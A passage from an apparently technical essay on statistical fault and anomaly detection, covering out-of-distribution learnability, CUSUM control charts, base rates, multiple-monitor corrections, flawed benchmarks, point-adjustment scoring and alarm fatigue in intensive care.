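Few people would choose such coordinates, but the choice between ordinary ones can matter as much. Suppose a server's response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of one second. Measured in seconds, the density is highest at zero, so a response after one millisecond looks normal. On a logarithmic scale, the density is highest at one second and about 368 times lower at one millisecond. If the server is responding that quickly because it is returning empty error pages, low density reveals the fault only on the logarithmic scale. Converting seconds to minutes would make no difference, because it changes every density by the same factor.

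Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give every reading any density one likes. They suggest dividing the density of healthy readings by the density of some background distribution that represents the anomalies, which cancels the effect of the coordinates. The observer then has to say in advance how anomalies are distributed. This is a serious drawback, since the reason for learning normal behaviour was that nobody could foresee the faults. Still, the fraud detector worked without a background distribution. Density can be a useful guide when somebody has chosen the measurements and their scales with likely faults in mind, but that choice already relies on some knowledge of the faults.

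### When can a detector of unfamiliar inputs be learned?

An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training records. Fang (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector for such inputs can be learned from normal examples alone, and gave conditions under which it can. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out the theory at greater length in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Detection counts as learnable if one method, given enough records, can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every combination of normal and out-of-distribution data under consideration.

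There is a proof that no method can learn the best detector from normal records alone for every combination of normal and foreign data. The problem arises when the two kinds of data overlap. Suppose 5% of a healthy tank's readings lie around 19 degrees, and 50% of a faulty tank's do. If one reading in 100 comes from a faulty tank, then among 10,000 readings about 495 healthy ones and 50 faulty ones lie around 19, and the best detector treats readings around 19 as normal. If half the readings come from faulty tanks, the numbers are 250 and 2,500, and the best detector flags them. Records of a healthy tank cannot show which case applies.

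Even when normal and faulty readings don't overlap, detection may not be learnable. There are always values between and beyond the recorded readings, and some of them could belong to a fault. Fang and colleagues prove that learning fails here for a broad class of detectors of limited complexity when the number of possible inputs is infinite. It can succeed under stronger conditions. For instance, if only a finite number of normal distributions are possible, it succeeds if and only if a single detector can be nearly optimal both for the normal data and for every kind of foreign data that might come with it. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

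Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful result by relaxing the definition. They allow methods that need an unpredictable number of records, as long as the method can detect when it has enough. Assuming separation alone still doesn't make learning possible, but assuming a guaranteed gap between normal and foreign data does. For example, if every faulty temperature lies more than 0.5 degrees from every healthy one, the observer can accept any reading within 0.5 degrees of a recorded one and reject the rest. This rule never accepts a faulty reading, and it rejects fewer and fewer healthy ones as the records grow. If the healthy range also has a known maximum width, the observer can work out in advance how many records will be enough.

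Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data, or at least the usual test data, have such convenient properties. Photographs of house numbers and of animals plausibly have them, but readings from a heater that weakens a little every day do not, because they move out of the healthy range without crossing any gap.

### Faults in the training records

So far the records have come from a healthy system. If some of them come from a faulty one, the detector learns to treat the fault as normal. Suppose a share s of the tank's records show the same faulty reading, and let M be the T-squared that this reading would have with clean records. With the contaminated records it becomes

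T² = (1 − s)M / (1 + sM).

Faulty records shift the average towards the fault and inflate the variance, which makes the fault harder to detect. For the reading (1.5, −1.5), M is 45. If 5% of the records are faulty, the score falls to 13.2, which is still above the limit of 9.2. If 10% are faulty, it falls to 7.4 and there is no alarm. A more extreme fault would not set off the alarm either, because the score stays below (1 − s) / s however large M is, and this bound is 9 when 10% of the records are faulty.

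The other methods have the same weakness. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders easily reconstructed anomalies that were present in the training data. In an isolation forest, a fault that recurs often enough forms its own cluster, and isolating one record from the others takes many cuts.

An observer can use estimates that a few bad records barely affect, such as the median instead of the average. *ExCal* (2026) mentions robust PCA, which tolerates scattered corruption in the records. Robust PCA does not always do better than ordinary PCA, however. In the table from *PaAno*, it scored 0.24, while ordinary PCA scored 0.31. No such method helps if most of the records are faulty, as with the heater that had run at half power since records began.

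### Updating the reference

A reference also goes out of date. Gabel notes that changes in workload or software can make both the historical logs and the model learned from them irrelevant. Updating the reference continually can keep it current, but a reference that adapts to legitimate changes will also adapt to faults that develop slowly.

Suppose the tank's owner uses a running average as the reference and updates it every day by a fraction k of the residual:

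reference(next) = reference + k × (reading − reference).

The threshold for the residual is 0.5 degrees. Suppose the heater weakens, so that the water cools by a further 0.04 degrees every day. The reference falls too, and the size of the residual approaches 0.04 / k. With k = 0.1 that is 0.4, so the alarm never sounds, however cold the water gets. With k = 0.02 the residual would approach 2, and it passes the threshold on day 15. But if the laboratory deliberately raises the temperature by 2 degrees, the reference with k = 0.02 takes much longer to adjust, and it causes a false alarm every day until it has.

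| Update fraction k | Alarm for the weakening heater | False alarms after a deliberate change of 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never updated) | Day 13 | Every day from then on |
| 0.02 | Day 15 | 69 days |
| 0.1 | Never | 14 days |

No value of k removes the conflict, because the temperature record alone can't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. The observer needs another source of information. If the laboratory logs its settings, the owner can keep the reference fixed until the log records a deliberate change, then reset it. Neighbouring tanks can serve as peers, provided that their heaters are not all wearing out at the same rate. The owner can also keep the specification's fixed limit of 18 degrees, which catches the weakening heater on day 51 whatever the value of k.

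## Setting the alarm

Every method so far compares a score, such as a residual or T-squared, with a threshold. In the first tank example, a threshold of 0.5 degrees caught the half-power heater at the first faulty reading, but only because the example had no random variation. Suppose now that splashes and brief gusts make a healthy tank's residual vary around zero, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Each step's disturbance is independent of the others.

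### Missed faults and false alarms

Let y be the number of standard deviations by which the water is colder than predicted. In a healthy tank, y averages 0. With the heater at half power, the water falls 1 degree short at every step, so y averages 2. The two sets of readings overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

| Alarm if y exceeds | False alarm rate | Share of faulty readings detected |
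|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% |

Plotting the last column against the middle one for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An observer who raised alarms at random in 30% of checks would flag 30% of faults and 30% of normal checks, so guessing gives a diagonal line, and a useful detector's curve lies above it. Changing the threshold only moves the observer along the curve. To get a better curve, the observer needs more information. Averaging four readings, for instance, means waiting for all four, but it halves the scatter. A threshold that gives 2.3% false alarms then detects 97.7% of faults instead of 50%.

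People often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a random faulty reading scores higher than a random healthy one. For the tank it is 0.92. The area includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those with false alarm rates of 30% or 40%, so a detector with a larger area may still be worse at the low rates that matter.

The best score for a single reading is the likelihood ratio, the probability density of the reading in a faulty system divided by its density in a healthy one. For the tank,

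likelihood ratio = e^(2y − 2).

A reading of y = 2 is therefore about 7.4 times as likely with the weak heater as with a sound one, and a reading of y = 1 is equally likely with either. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites Neyman and Pearson's result that, among all tests with a given false alarm rate, the one that compares this likelihood ratio with a threshold misses the fewest faults.

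In the tank the ratio rises with y, so a threshold on y is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio. Some faults need a different test. Suppose a broken logger records almost exactly the predicted value every time, so that y still averages 0 but has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The likelihood ratio is then 10 at y = 0 and falls below 1 once y is more than about 0.2 from zero, so the best test raises an alarm when the reading is too close to the prediction. The observer has to know what the fault looks like, as with the density ratio that Le Lan and Dinh suggested.

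### Costs and base rates

Where to put the threshold depends on what the two errors cost and on the base rate, which is how often the fault is present before anyone checks. An alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent is higher than the expected cost of a needless inspection, which happens when

likelihood ratio > (share of healthy checks / share of faulty checks) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault).

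Suppose missing the weak heater costs 100 times as much as a needless inspection. If the fault is present in 1 in 100 checks, the right-hand side is 99 × 0.01, or about 1, and the best threshold is y = 1. If it is present in 1 in 10,000 checks, the right-hand side is about 100 and the best threshold rises to y = 3.3, where the detector catches only about 10% of faults.

At that lower base rate the detector is hardly worth having. If a needless inspection counts as a loss of 1, the total loss over 10,000 checks without a detector is 100, from the one missed fault. With the threshold at 3.3, the loss is about 95. With the threshold left at 1, it is about 1,600, nearly all from false alarms. A detector that was well adjusted for a common fault can be much worse than no detector when the fault is rare.

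Axelsson gives a well-known example of the same problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). A condition is present in 1 of 10,000 cases. A test detects it 99% of the time and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy cases. In a million checks:

- 100 cases have the fault, and the test detects 99 of them;
- 999,900 cases are healthy, and the test raises a false alarm in 9,999 of them.

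Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which is about 1%. In general, if p is the base rate, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)a).

Improving the detection rate to 100% would leave the share of alarms that signal real malfunctions at about 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%, and cutting the rate to 0.01% would raise the share to 50%.

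Axelsson applies the formula to a small computer installation that he assumes produces a million log records a day, in which two intrusions leave traces in 10 records each. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and operators tend to ignore a detector with so many false alarms. He expects the problem to grow, since faster computers produce more records and intrusions are unlikely to increase as quickly.

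These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, and Axelsson concedes that the scenario may not suit detectors that look for unusual users, because a stolen account could leave traces in many more records. But the calculation holds wherever faults are much rarer than checks. It also explains why a lack of alarms can be falsely reassuring. In his installation, 99.998% of records are harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about almost every record.

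Ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Another compromise is to follow the first check with a second.

### A second check

Suppose a second check has the same rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's. It confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones. About half of the confirmed alarms are now real, compared with 1% before, and a third such check would raise the share to 99%. Requiring two checks to agree lowers the detection rate only slightly, to 98%. An observer who is more worried about missed faults can instead raise an alarm if either check does, which detects 99.99% of faults but doubles the false alarm rate to about 2%.

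In practice, whatever causes a false alarm in the first check often causes one in the second. If a tenth of the first check's false alarms come from draughts that also set off the second, about 1,000 false alarms pass both checks for that reason, and about 90 more pass by chance. Only 8% of confirmed alarms are then real. Repeating the same measurement is the least useful kind of second check, since a biased thermometer will be just as biased a minute later. A check that relies on a different physical effect, such as the heater's electric current, shares fewer causes of error with the first. But even independently written programs failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment, which is a reason to measure the overlap rather than assume there is none.

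### Control charts

Most monitors check a system repeatedly, so even a low false alarm rate eventually produces a false alarm. The observer cares about how long the monitor runs before a false alarm and how quickly it detects a real fault.

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor factory processes. In its simplest form, the observer plots each reading and raises an alarm if it lies more than three standard deviations from the healthy average. This is called a three-sigma chart, after the Greek letter statisticians use for the standard deviation. In a healthy process, each reading has a 0.27% chance of falling outside these limits, so the average wait for a false alarm is 1 / 0.0027 ≈ 370 readings. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first 100 readings is 24%.

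If a fault shifts the average by one standard deviation, the chance that a reading falls outside the limits rises to only 2.28%. Detection then takes an average of 1 / 0.0228 ≈ 44 readings. The chart is slow because it tests each reading separately. Twenty somewhat high readings in a row would be strong evidence of a shift, but the chart gives no alarm unless one of them crosses the limit.

Some observers therefore add rules about patterns, such as raising an alarm after seven consecutive readings on the same side of the average. These rules detect small shifts sooner. But a healthy process produces such a run about once in 127 readings, so this rule alone causes almost three times as many false alarms as the three-sigma limits.

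### The cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that adds up the evidence from successive readings, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. When readings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. For a shift of d standard deviations, the logarithm of the ratio for one reading is

d × (y − d/2).

It averages less than zero while the system is healthy and more than zero after the shift. Dropping the constant factor d gives the CUSUM's recursion:

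sum(next) = max(0, sum + y − allowance).

The allowance is half the shift that the observer most wants to detect. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this choice detects that shift with the shortest delay among CUSUM charts with the same average time to a false alarm. For a shift of one standard deviation, the allowance is 0.5. A common limit is 5. The sum reaches this limit when the readings since the sum was last zero are about 148 times (e⁵) as likely with the shift as without it.

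The sum never goes below zero because old healthy readings would otherwise hide a new fault. Without this limit, the sum would be about −500 after 1,000 healthy readings, and after a shift of one standard deviation, it would take roughly another 1,000 readings to return to zero.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a simulated series in which the average rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The calculation below uses the readings rounded to two decimal places.

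| Reading | y | Sum so far + y − 0.5 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0 − 1.96 − 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0 + 1.24 − 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.74 + 0.25 − 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 0.49 + 2.14 − 0.5 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 2.13 − 0.95 − 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.68 − 0.03 − 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 0.15 + 1.95 − 0.5 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.60 + 1.89 − 0.5 | 2.99 |
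| 10 | 1.86 | 2.99 + 1.86 − 0.5 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.35 + 1.14 − 0.5 | 4.99 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 4.99 + 1.43 − 0.5 | 5.92 |

The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the shift. A three-sigma chart would have raised no alarm, and the most extreme reading in the series, 2.14, came before the shift. The point where the sum last rose from zero is an estimate of when the fault began. Here that is reading 2, six readings too early, because a few high readings before the shift kept the sum slightly above zero.

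This version detects only increases. To detect decreases as well, the observer keeps a second sum with the sign of y reversed. The chapter compares the average number of readings before an alarm for such a pair of sums and for other charts:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 | 465 |
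| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM chart gives fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and still detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. It is slower only for large shifts, so many observers run both charts together.

With a head start, the sums begin at 2.5 instead of 0. This suits a newly repaired machine, since the repair may have failed and left the fault present from the first reading. The last column is for a running average with an update fraction of 0.2. The tank's owner used a similar average as the reference, but here the reference stays fixed and the observer raises an alarm when the average strays too far from it.

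Accumulating evidence also helps detect the thermometer's bias, which the Kalman filter partly absorbed. The residual settled at only 0.67 standard deviations, but that exceeds the allowance by 0.17 at each step, so even an observer who starts late can expect the sum to reach 5 within about 30 readings.

### How fast can detection be?

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden asked how short the detection delay can be if false alarms must be rare. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), much of his early work on such problems came from collaborating with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden required the average time to a false alarm to be at least some value T, and looked for the rule that met this requirement with the smallest worst-case delay. The worst-case delay is the average delay when the fault begins at the least favourable moment and after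 the least favourable readings. For a CUSUM, the worst case is a fault that begins when the sum is at zero.

Lorden proved that the ratio of the CUSUM's delay to the shortest possible delay approaches 1 as T grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that, for any T, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM with the matching limit. Xie and colleagues note that this result requires modifying the recursion slightly. It also assumes that the readings are independent and the observer knows their distribution both before and after the fault. It applies to a single sum for one kind of shift, not to the pair of sums in the comparison above.

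For large T the shortest delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln T / D,

where D is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per reading after the fault has begun. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how much information each reading gives about the fault. For a shift of d standard deviations in normally distributed readings, D = d²/2. With d = 1 and T = 465, the formula gives 6.14 / 0.5 ≈ 12 readings, compared with the 10.4 in the table.

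Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10 / 0.5 ≈ 4.6 readings to the CUSUM's delay. To achieve the same with a three-sigma chart, the observer would have to widen the limits to about 3.64 standard deviations, and the delay would grow from 44 readings to about 240. Small faults take much longer to detect, since halving the shift divides D by four and so makes the delay about four times as long.

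The best rule depends on the aim. Xie and colleagues report that a chart that judges each reading alone is the best choice if only immediate detection counts, for instance because the damage happens at once. Albert Shiryaev found the best rule for an observer who knows the base rate, a fixed probability that the fault begins at any given step. After every reading, the observer updates the probability that the fault has already begun, and raises the alarm when it crosses a threshold.

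### Correlated readings and unknown faults

The waiting times in the table assume independent readings, but real readings are often correlated. As an extreme case, suppose a logger records every temperature four times. A single healthy reading of y = 1.8 then adds 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 to the sum, enough to set off the alarm by itself. About 8% of healthy readings are at least 1.75 standard deviations above or below the average, so the CUSUM will give a false alarm at least once in 50 records on average, instead of once in 465. Slow draughts cause a milder form of this effect because each reading partly repeats the last.

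The remedy is to judge each reading by what a healthy system would have produced given the readings before it. Xie and colleagues describe a CUSUM that adds up likelihood ratios calculated this way. Under some conditions, it again achieves the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare. A Kalman filter already makes much of this adjustment, because its residuals are uncorrelated in a healthy system if its model is right. The simpler parity residuals are correlated even in a healthy system, because a random thermometer error of 1 degree raises one residual by 1 and lowers the next by 0.9.

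The CUSUM also accumulates any error in the reference. If the observer's estimate of the healthy average is wrong by half a standard deviation, a healthy system looks exactly like one with a shift of that size. According to the table, the CUSUM will then give a false alarm after about 38 readings, and the three-sigma chart after about 155. A chart that is more sensitive to small faults therefore needs a more accurate reference.

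An observer who does not know what the fault will look like cannot calculate the likelihood ratio. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 still detects larger shifts well, but with a shift of 0.4 standard deviations the sum falls by 0.1 per reading on average, so it reaches the limit only by chance. If a fault makes the readings scatter more without changing their average, this CUSUM is the wrong score to use.

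One solution is the generalised likelihood ratio. At every step it tries each possible starting time for the fault and finds the size of shift that best fits the readings since then. Another solution takes a weighted average over the possible shifts. Both can detect faults of many sizes, but Xie and colleagues point out that neither score generally has a simple recursion like the CUSUM's. The observer therefore has to store old readings and search them again, usually only within a recent window to save time. A third solution is to design the test for the hardest case within a stated range of possible distributions.

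When the observer replaces the true likelihood ratio with an approximation, the optimality theorems no longer apply exactly. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) states this explicitly, claims no optimality for its own rules, and instead calculates a bound on the extra delay.

### Many monitors at once

A data centre may run a separate chart for each of 1,000 servers. If all the servers are healthy and every chart uses three-sigma limits, each round of readings produces 1,000 × 0.0027 = 2.7 false alarms on average. If the charts are independent, 93% of rounds contain at least one. If the charts are correlated, the average is still 2.7, but the false alarms come in clusters. For example, a warm afternoon may set off fifty charts together after many rounds with none. A doctor who orders many tests for a healthy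 patient also risks getting false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of monitors. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a round at or below 0.27%, each of the 1,000 charts is allowed a rate of 0.00027%. That requires limits of about 4.7 standard deviations, which raises the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 44 readings to about 9,000. With CUSUM charts, the same correction adds only ln 1,000 / 0.5 ≈ 14 readings, by the formula for the delay.

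A less strict aim is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This suits an operator who can inspect twenty servers and doesn't mind if two of them turn out to be healthy. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. For each of the m monitors, calculate the probability that a healthy system would give a score at least as extreme as the one observed.
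2. Sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last one in the list that is no larger than its position × q / m, where q is the permitted share of false alarms.
4. Raise an alarm for that monitor and all those before it.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 servers have probabilities of 0.0015, the rest have much larger ones, and q is 10%. The limit for the twentieth-smallest probability is 20 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.002, so the procedure flags all 20. The Bonferroni correction with the same 10% would flag none, because its limit for every server is 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001.

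This procedure handles a single round. Monitoring that never ends is harder. If no server ever fails, any chart with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one, and the share of alarms that are false will be 100%. To keep the false discovery rate low forever, the observer has to raise the threshold as time passes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that a fault that begins late must then cross a very high threshold and may take a long time to detect, and that no procedure of this kind can keep the worst-case delay small. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) therefore uses a different criterion, "error over patience", which, as its name suggests, weighs errors against the time spent waiting. A simpler method is to give each chart its own average time to a false alarm, which controls the number of false alarms per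 week but not the share of alarms that are false.

If one fault is likely to affect many monitors, the observer can combine their scores instead of correcting each one. Suppose a failing cooling system shifts the readings of 100 servers by a tenth of a standard deviation each. Each chart alone gains only 0.1²/2 = 0.005 units of information per reading, and a CUSUM tuned to such a small shift would need more than a thousand readings to detect it. Together, 100 independent servers provide 0.5 units per round, as much as a single server whose readings have shifted by one standard deviation, so about ten rounds are enough. The sum works much less well when only one server is faulty, because random variation in the other 99 obscures its signal. For faults that affect a few unknown monitors, Xie and colleagues describe a score that assumes each monitor has only a small probability of being affected,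 so that healthy monitors contribute little to the total.

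## Testing the detector and handling its alarms

The false alarm rates and delays calculated so far hold only if healthy and faulty readings behave as the observer assumed. The observer has to test a detector to find out how it performs on a real system, but real faults are often so rare that waiting for enough of them would take years.

False alarms are easier to test for than missed faults, because healthy operation is plentiful. If a detector gives a false alarm once a month on average, at random times, the chance of three months without one is e⁻³, or 5%. Three quiet months on a healthy system are therefore fairly good evidence that the detector's false alarm rate is below one a month. The calculation for missed faults is similar, but the test requires faults. A detector that misses 10% of faults has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so even a perfect result on 30 test faults doesn't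 rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%.

### Injected, replayed and held-out faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and checking whether the alarm sounds. The tank's owner could turn the heater down to half power without telling whoever watches the detector, or add 1 degree to the thermometer's readings in software. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down the company's own servers at random to check that the service keeps working. Because the tester knows exactly when an injected fault began, the test also measures the detection delay. However, injected faults tend to be cleaner than real ones. A reading that jumps by exactly 1 degree is much easier to detect than a thermometer that drifts by 1 degree over a year. Some faults are also too dangerous to inject, such as a relief valve stuck open on a running reactor.

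Replay tests a detector on real faults. The observer runs it on the records of past incidents, giving it at each moment only the data recorded by then, and notes when it would have raised the alarm. But the archive holds only incidents that somebody noticed and measurements that somebody recorded. Replaying the Three Mile Island accident can't show how well a detector uses the position of the relief valve, because no instrument recorded it. A replay also can't show whether an operator would have believed the alarm.

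A third method tests how well the detector catches unfamiliar types of fault. The observer keeps one type of fault out of development and uses it only in the final test. Suppose the tank's owner tunes a detector on weak heaters and poor insulation, and it catches 95% of new cases of both but only 40% of biased thermometers. The 95% is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector would catch other unfamiliar faults. The test is worthless if the owner looked at the biased thermometers while choosing the measurements or the threshold.

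Even a held-out fault is new only to the detector, since a person had to know about it to hold it out. Nobody would have thought of testing a Boeing 787 for a fault that appears after 248 days unless they already suspected the counter. However, an incident log gives some idea of how often to expect a new kind of fault. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the chance of meeting a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If six of the 40 incidents in a log are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. This estimate assumes that the mix of faults stays the same, although a software update can change it overnight, and it does not show whether the detector would catch the new fault.

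### Flawed benchmarks

Researchers usually compare detectors on shared recordings in which somebody has labelled the anomalies. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh examined the most popular collections, from Yahoo, NASA and others. They called a recording trivial if a single line of code, using only basic operations such as averages and differences, could pick out its anomalies. Of Yahoo's 367 recordings, 316 were trivial, and for 193 of those the code only had to flag every jump between successive readings above a certain size. Wu and Keogh used the labels to find the best settings, so their one-liners are not usable detectors. But a complicated method's high score on such data does not show that the complexity was necessary.

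Many labels were also doubtful. A much-used record of demand for New York taxis has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. The anomaly attributed to the marathon came from the clocks changing that day. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that stood out as much, including Independence Day and a wave of street protests. A detector that found those and missed the labelled five would score zero. None of these events is a malfunction, so even a perfect score would show only that a detector can find unusual days.

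They criticised test sets in which anomalies filled more than half the data, and also recordings with many separate anomalies. They imagined a weakening pump that spoils a batch on ten nights in a row. One detector catches only the first night and another only the last. Both have found one anomaly in ten, but the first would have saved ten batches and the second just one. In some collections, anomalies also cluster near the end of recordings because machines often run until they break, so a program that flagged only the last reading would score well.

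Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR archive, in which each of 250 recordings contains a single anomaly that the detector must locate. They confirmed some labels with a second source. In one pulse recording the anomaly is hard to see, but an electrocardiogram made at the same time shows an abnormal heartbeat there. They made other anomalies by hand. In a recording of the footsteps of a person with a limp, they replaced one step of the good foot with a step of the weak one, and nine out of ten volunteers could find it. The archive does not measure false alarms on healthy recordings, because the detector must always pick one location as the anomaly. Wu and Keogh say that measuring false alarms needs a separate test.

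Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room*, object that real recordings usually contain more than one anomaly, so labelling only the most obvious one counts other suspicious stretches as normal. Their own benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 recordings from 40 datasets. Four people checked the labels with the help of existing detectors. Some recordings come from single sensors of larger machines, and of these Liu and Paparrizos kept only the ones on which existing detectors scored best. This helps to remove bad labels, but it also excludes faults that no current detector can find. When they ran 40 detectors on the collection, simple and statistical methods often beat elaborate neural networks.

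Another way to get reliable labels is to build tasks with known answers. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) gives teams of language-model agents puzzles made of many small steps, and a program checks every step against the right answer. The mistakes are real, and the researchers can generate new recordings when new models appear. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 30.4% of the failed steps occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so checking only the final answer would have missed them. But about 20% of the steps in the test data are wrong, so a detector that does well there may still raise too many false alarms where mistakes are rare.

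### Point adjustment

Scoring rules can mislead as much as the data. Point adjustment credits a detector with a whole fault period for a single hit, on the grounds that one alarm is enough to make an operator look and find the rest. A detector that flags 5% of readings at random has only a 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% chance of missing every reading in a period of 100, so the rule credits it with detecting 99.4% of such faults.

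Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty readings that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a recording of 10,000 readings contains ten fault periods of 100 readings each. On average, the random detector gets the following scores:

| | Faulty readings credited | Healthy readings flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
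|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 50 | 450 | 10% | 5% | 0.07 |
| With point adjustment | 994 | 450 | 69% | 99% | 0.81 |

The adjustment improves precision as well as recall, because a lucky hit counts a hundred times and a false alarm only once.

Point adjustment also inflates scores on real benchmarks. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that random guesses get F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.97 with point adjustment, depending on the dataset, and 0.08 to 0.23 without it. Many published detectors had scored no better than random guesses did with the adjustment. According to *Position* (2024), almost all recent deep-learning methods relied on point adjustment, often without making this clear, and some papers compared their adjusted scores with other methods' unadjusted ones.

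If one warning during a fault is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score that counts recall by fault period and precision by individual reading. The random detector scores 0.18 on this measure. A stricter rule requires the detector to flag at least one of the first five readings of a fault, which the random detector does only 23% of the time. Another requires it to flag at least 20% of the fault period. The random detector almost never does this, but neither does a good detector that sounds only once, at the start of the fault. The right rule depends on what the operator does with the alarm.

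Newer measures also have a weakness. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) used eleven of them to score random detectors on the UCR archive, and counted the recordings on which a random detector scored within 10% of the best of six real ones. With one random attempt per recording, this happened on at most 11% of recordings for any measure. Lyu then kept only the best of several random attempts, as a researcher might do when rerunning a method and reporting the best run.

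| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (rewards flags close to the fault) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A random detector's ROC area averages 0.5, but it varies a lot when a recording has only one fault, so someone who tries often enough will get a high value. Luck affects precision much less. Typically only 0.34% of a recording is faulty, so about 0.34% of random flags are right, whatever the threshold. Lyu favours measures based on precision in a preprint, and Liu and Paparrizos favour them too. The survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) also rejects point adjustment, but warns that the plain area under the precision–recall curve often fails to separate good detectors from bad ones. With any measure, it would help to report how many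 runs the score was picked from.

### Alarms in intensive care

A detector can pass all these tests and still fail because nobody responds to its alarms. In 2010 a patient died in an American hospital after several low heart rate alarms that none of the staff on duty remembered hearing. Investigators blamed alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many alarms stop noticing them.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, measured how many alarms nurses face. They stored every alarm from all 461 patients in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

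Four nurse scientists judged whether 12,671 audible alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm were true or false, using seven channels of the electrocardiogram and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen readings. Two of them rated 300 of the alarms independently and agreed on 95%. Overall, the four judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for an abnormally slow rhythm.

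One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, so the average is not very typical. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The study did not measure how many faults the alarms missed, because the nurses examined only moments when an alarm had sounded.

True alarms often needed no action either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 502 were real. One patient had 334 of those, and an implanted device stopped each episode. Of the remaining 168, only 12 were for episodes lasting at least 30 seconds, the duration at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. Nurses must not miss alarms like these 12 among the thousands of others, because the episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

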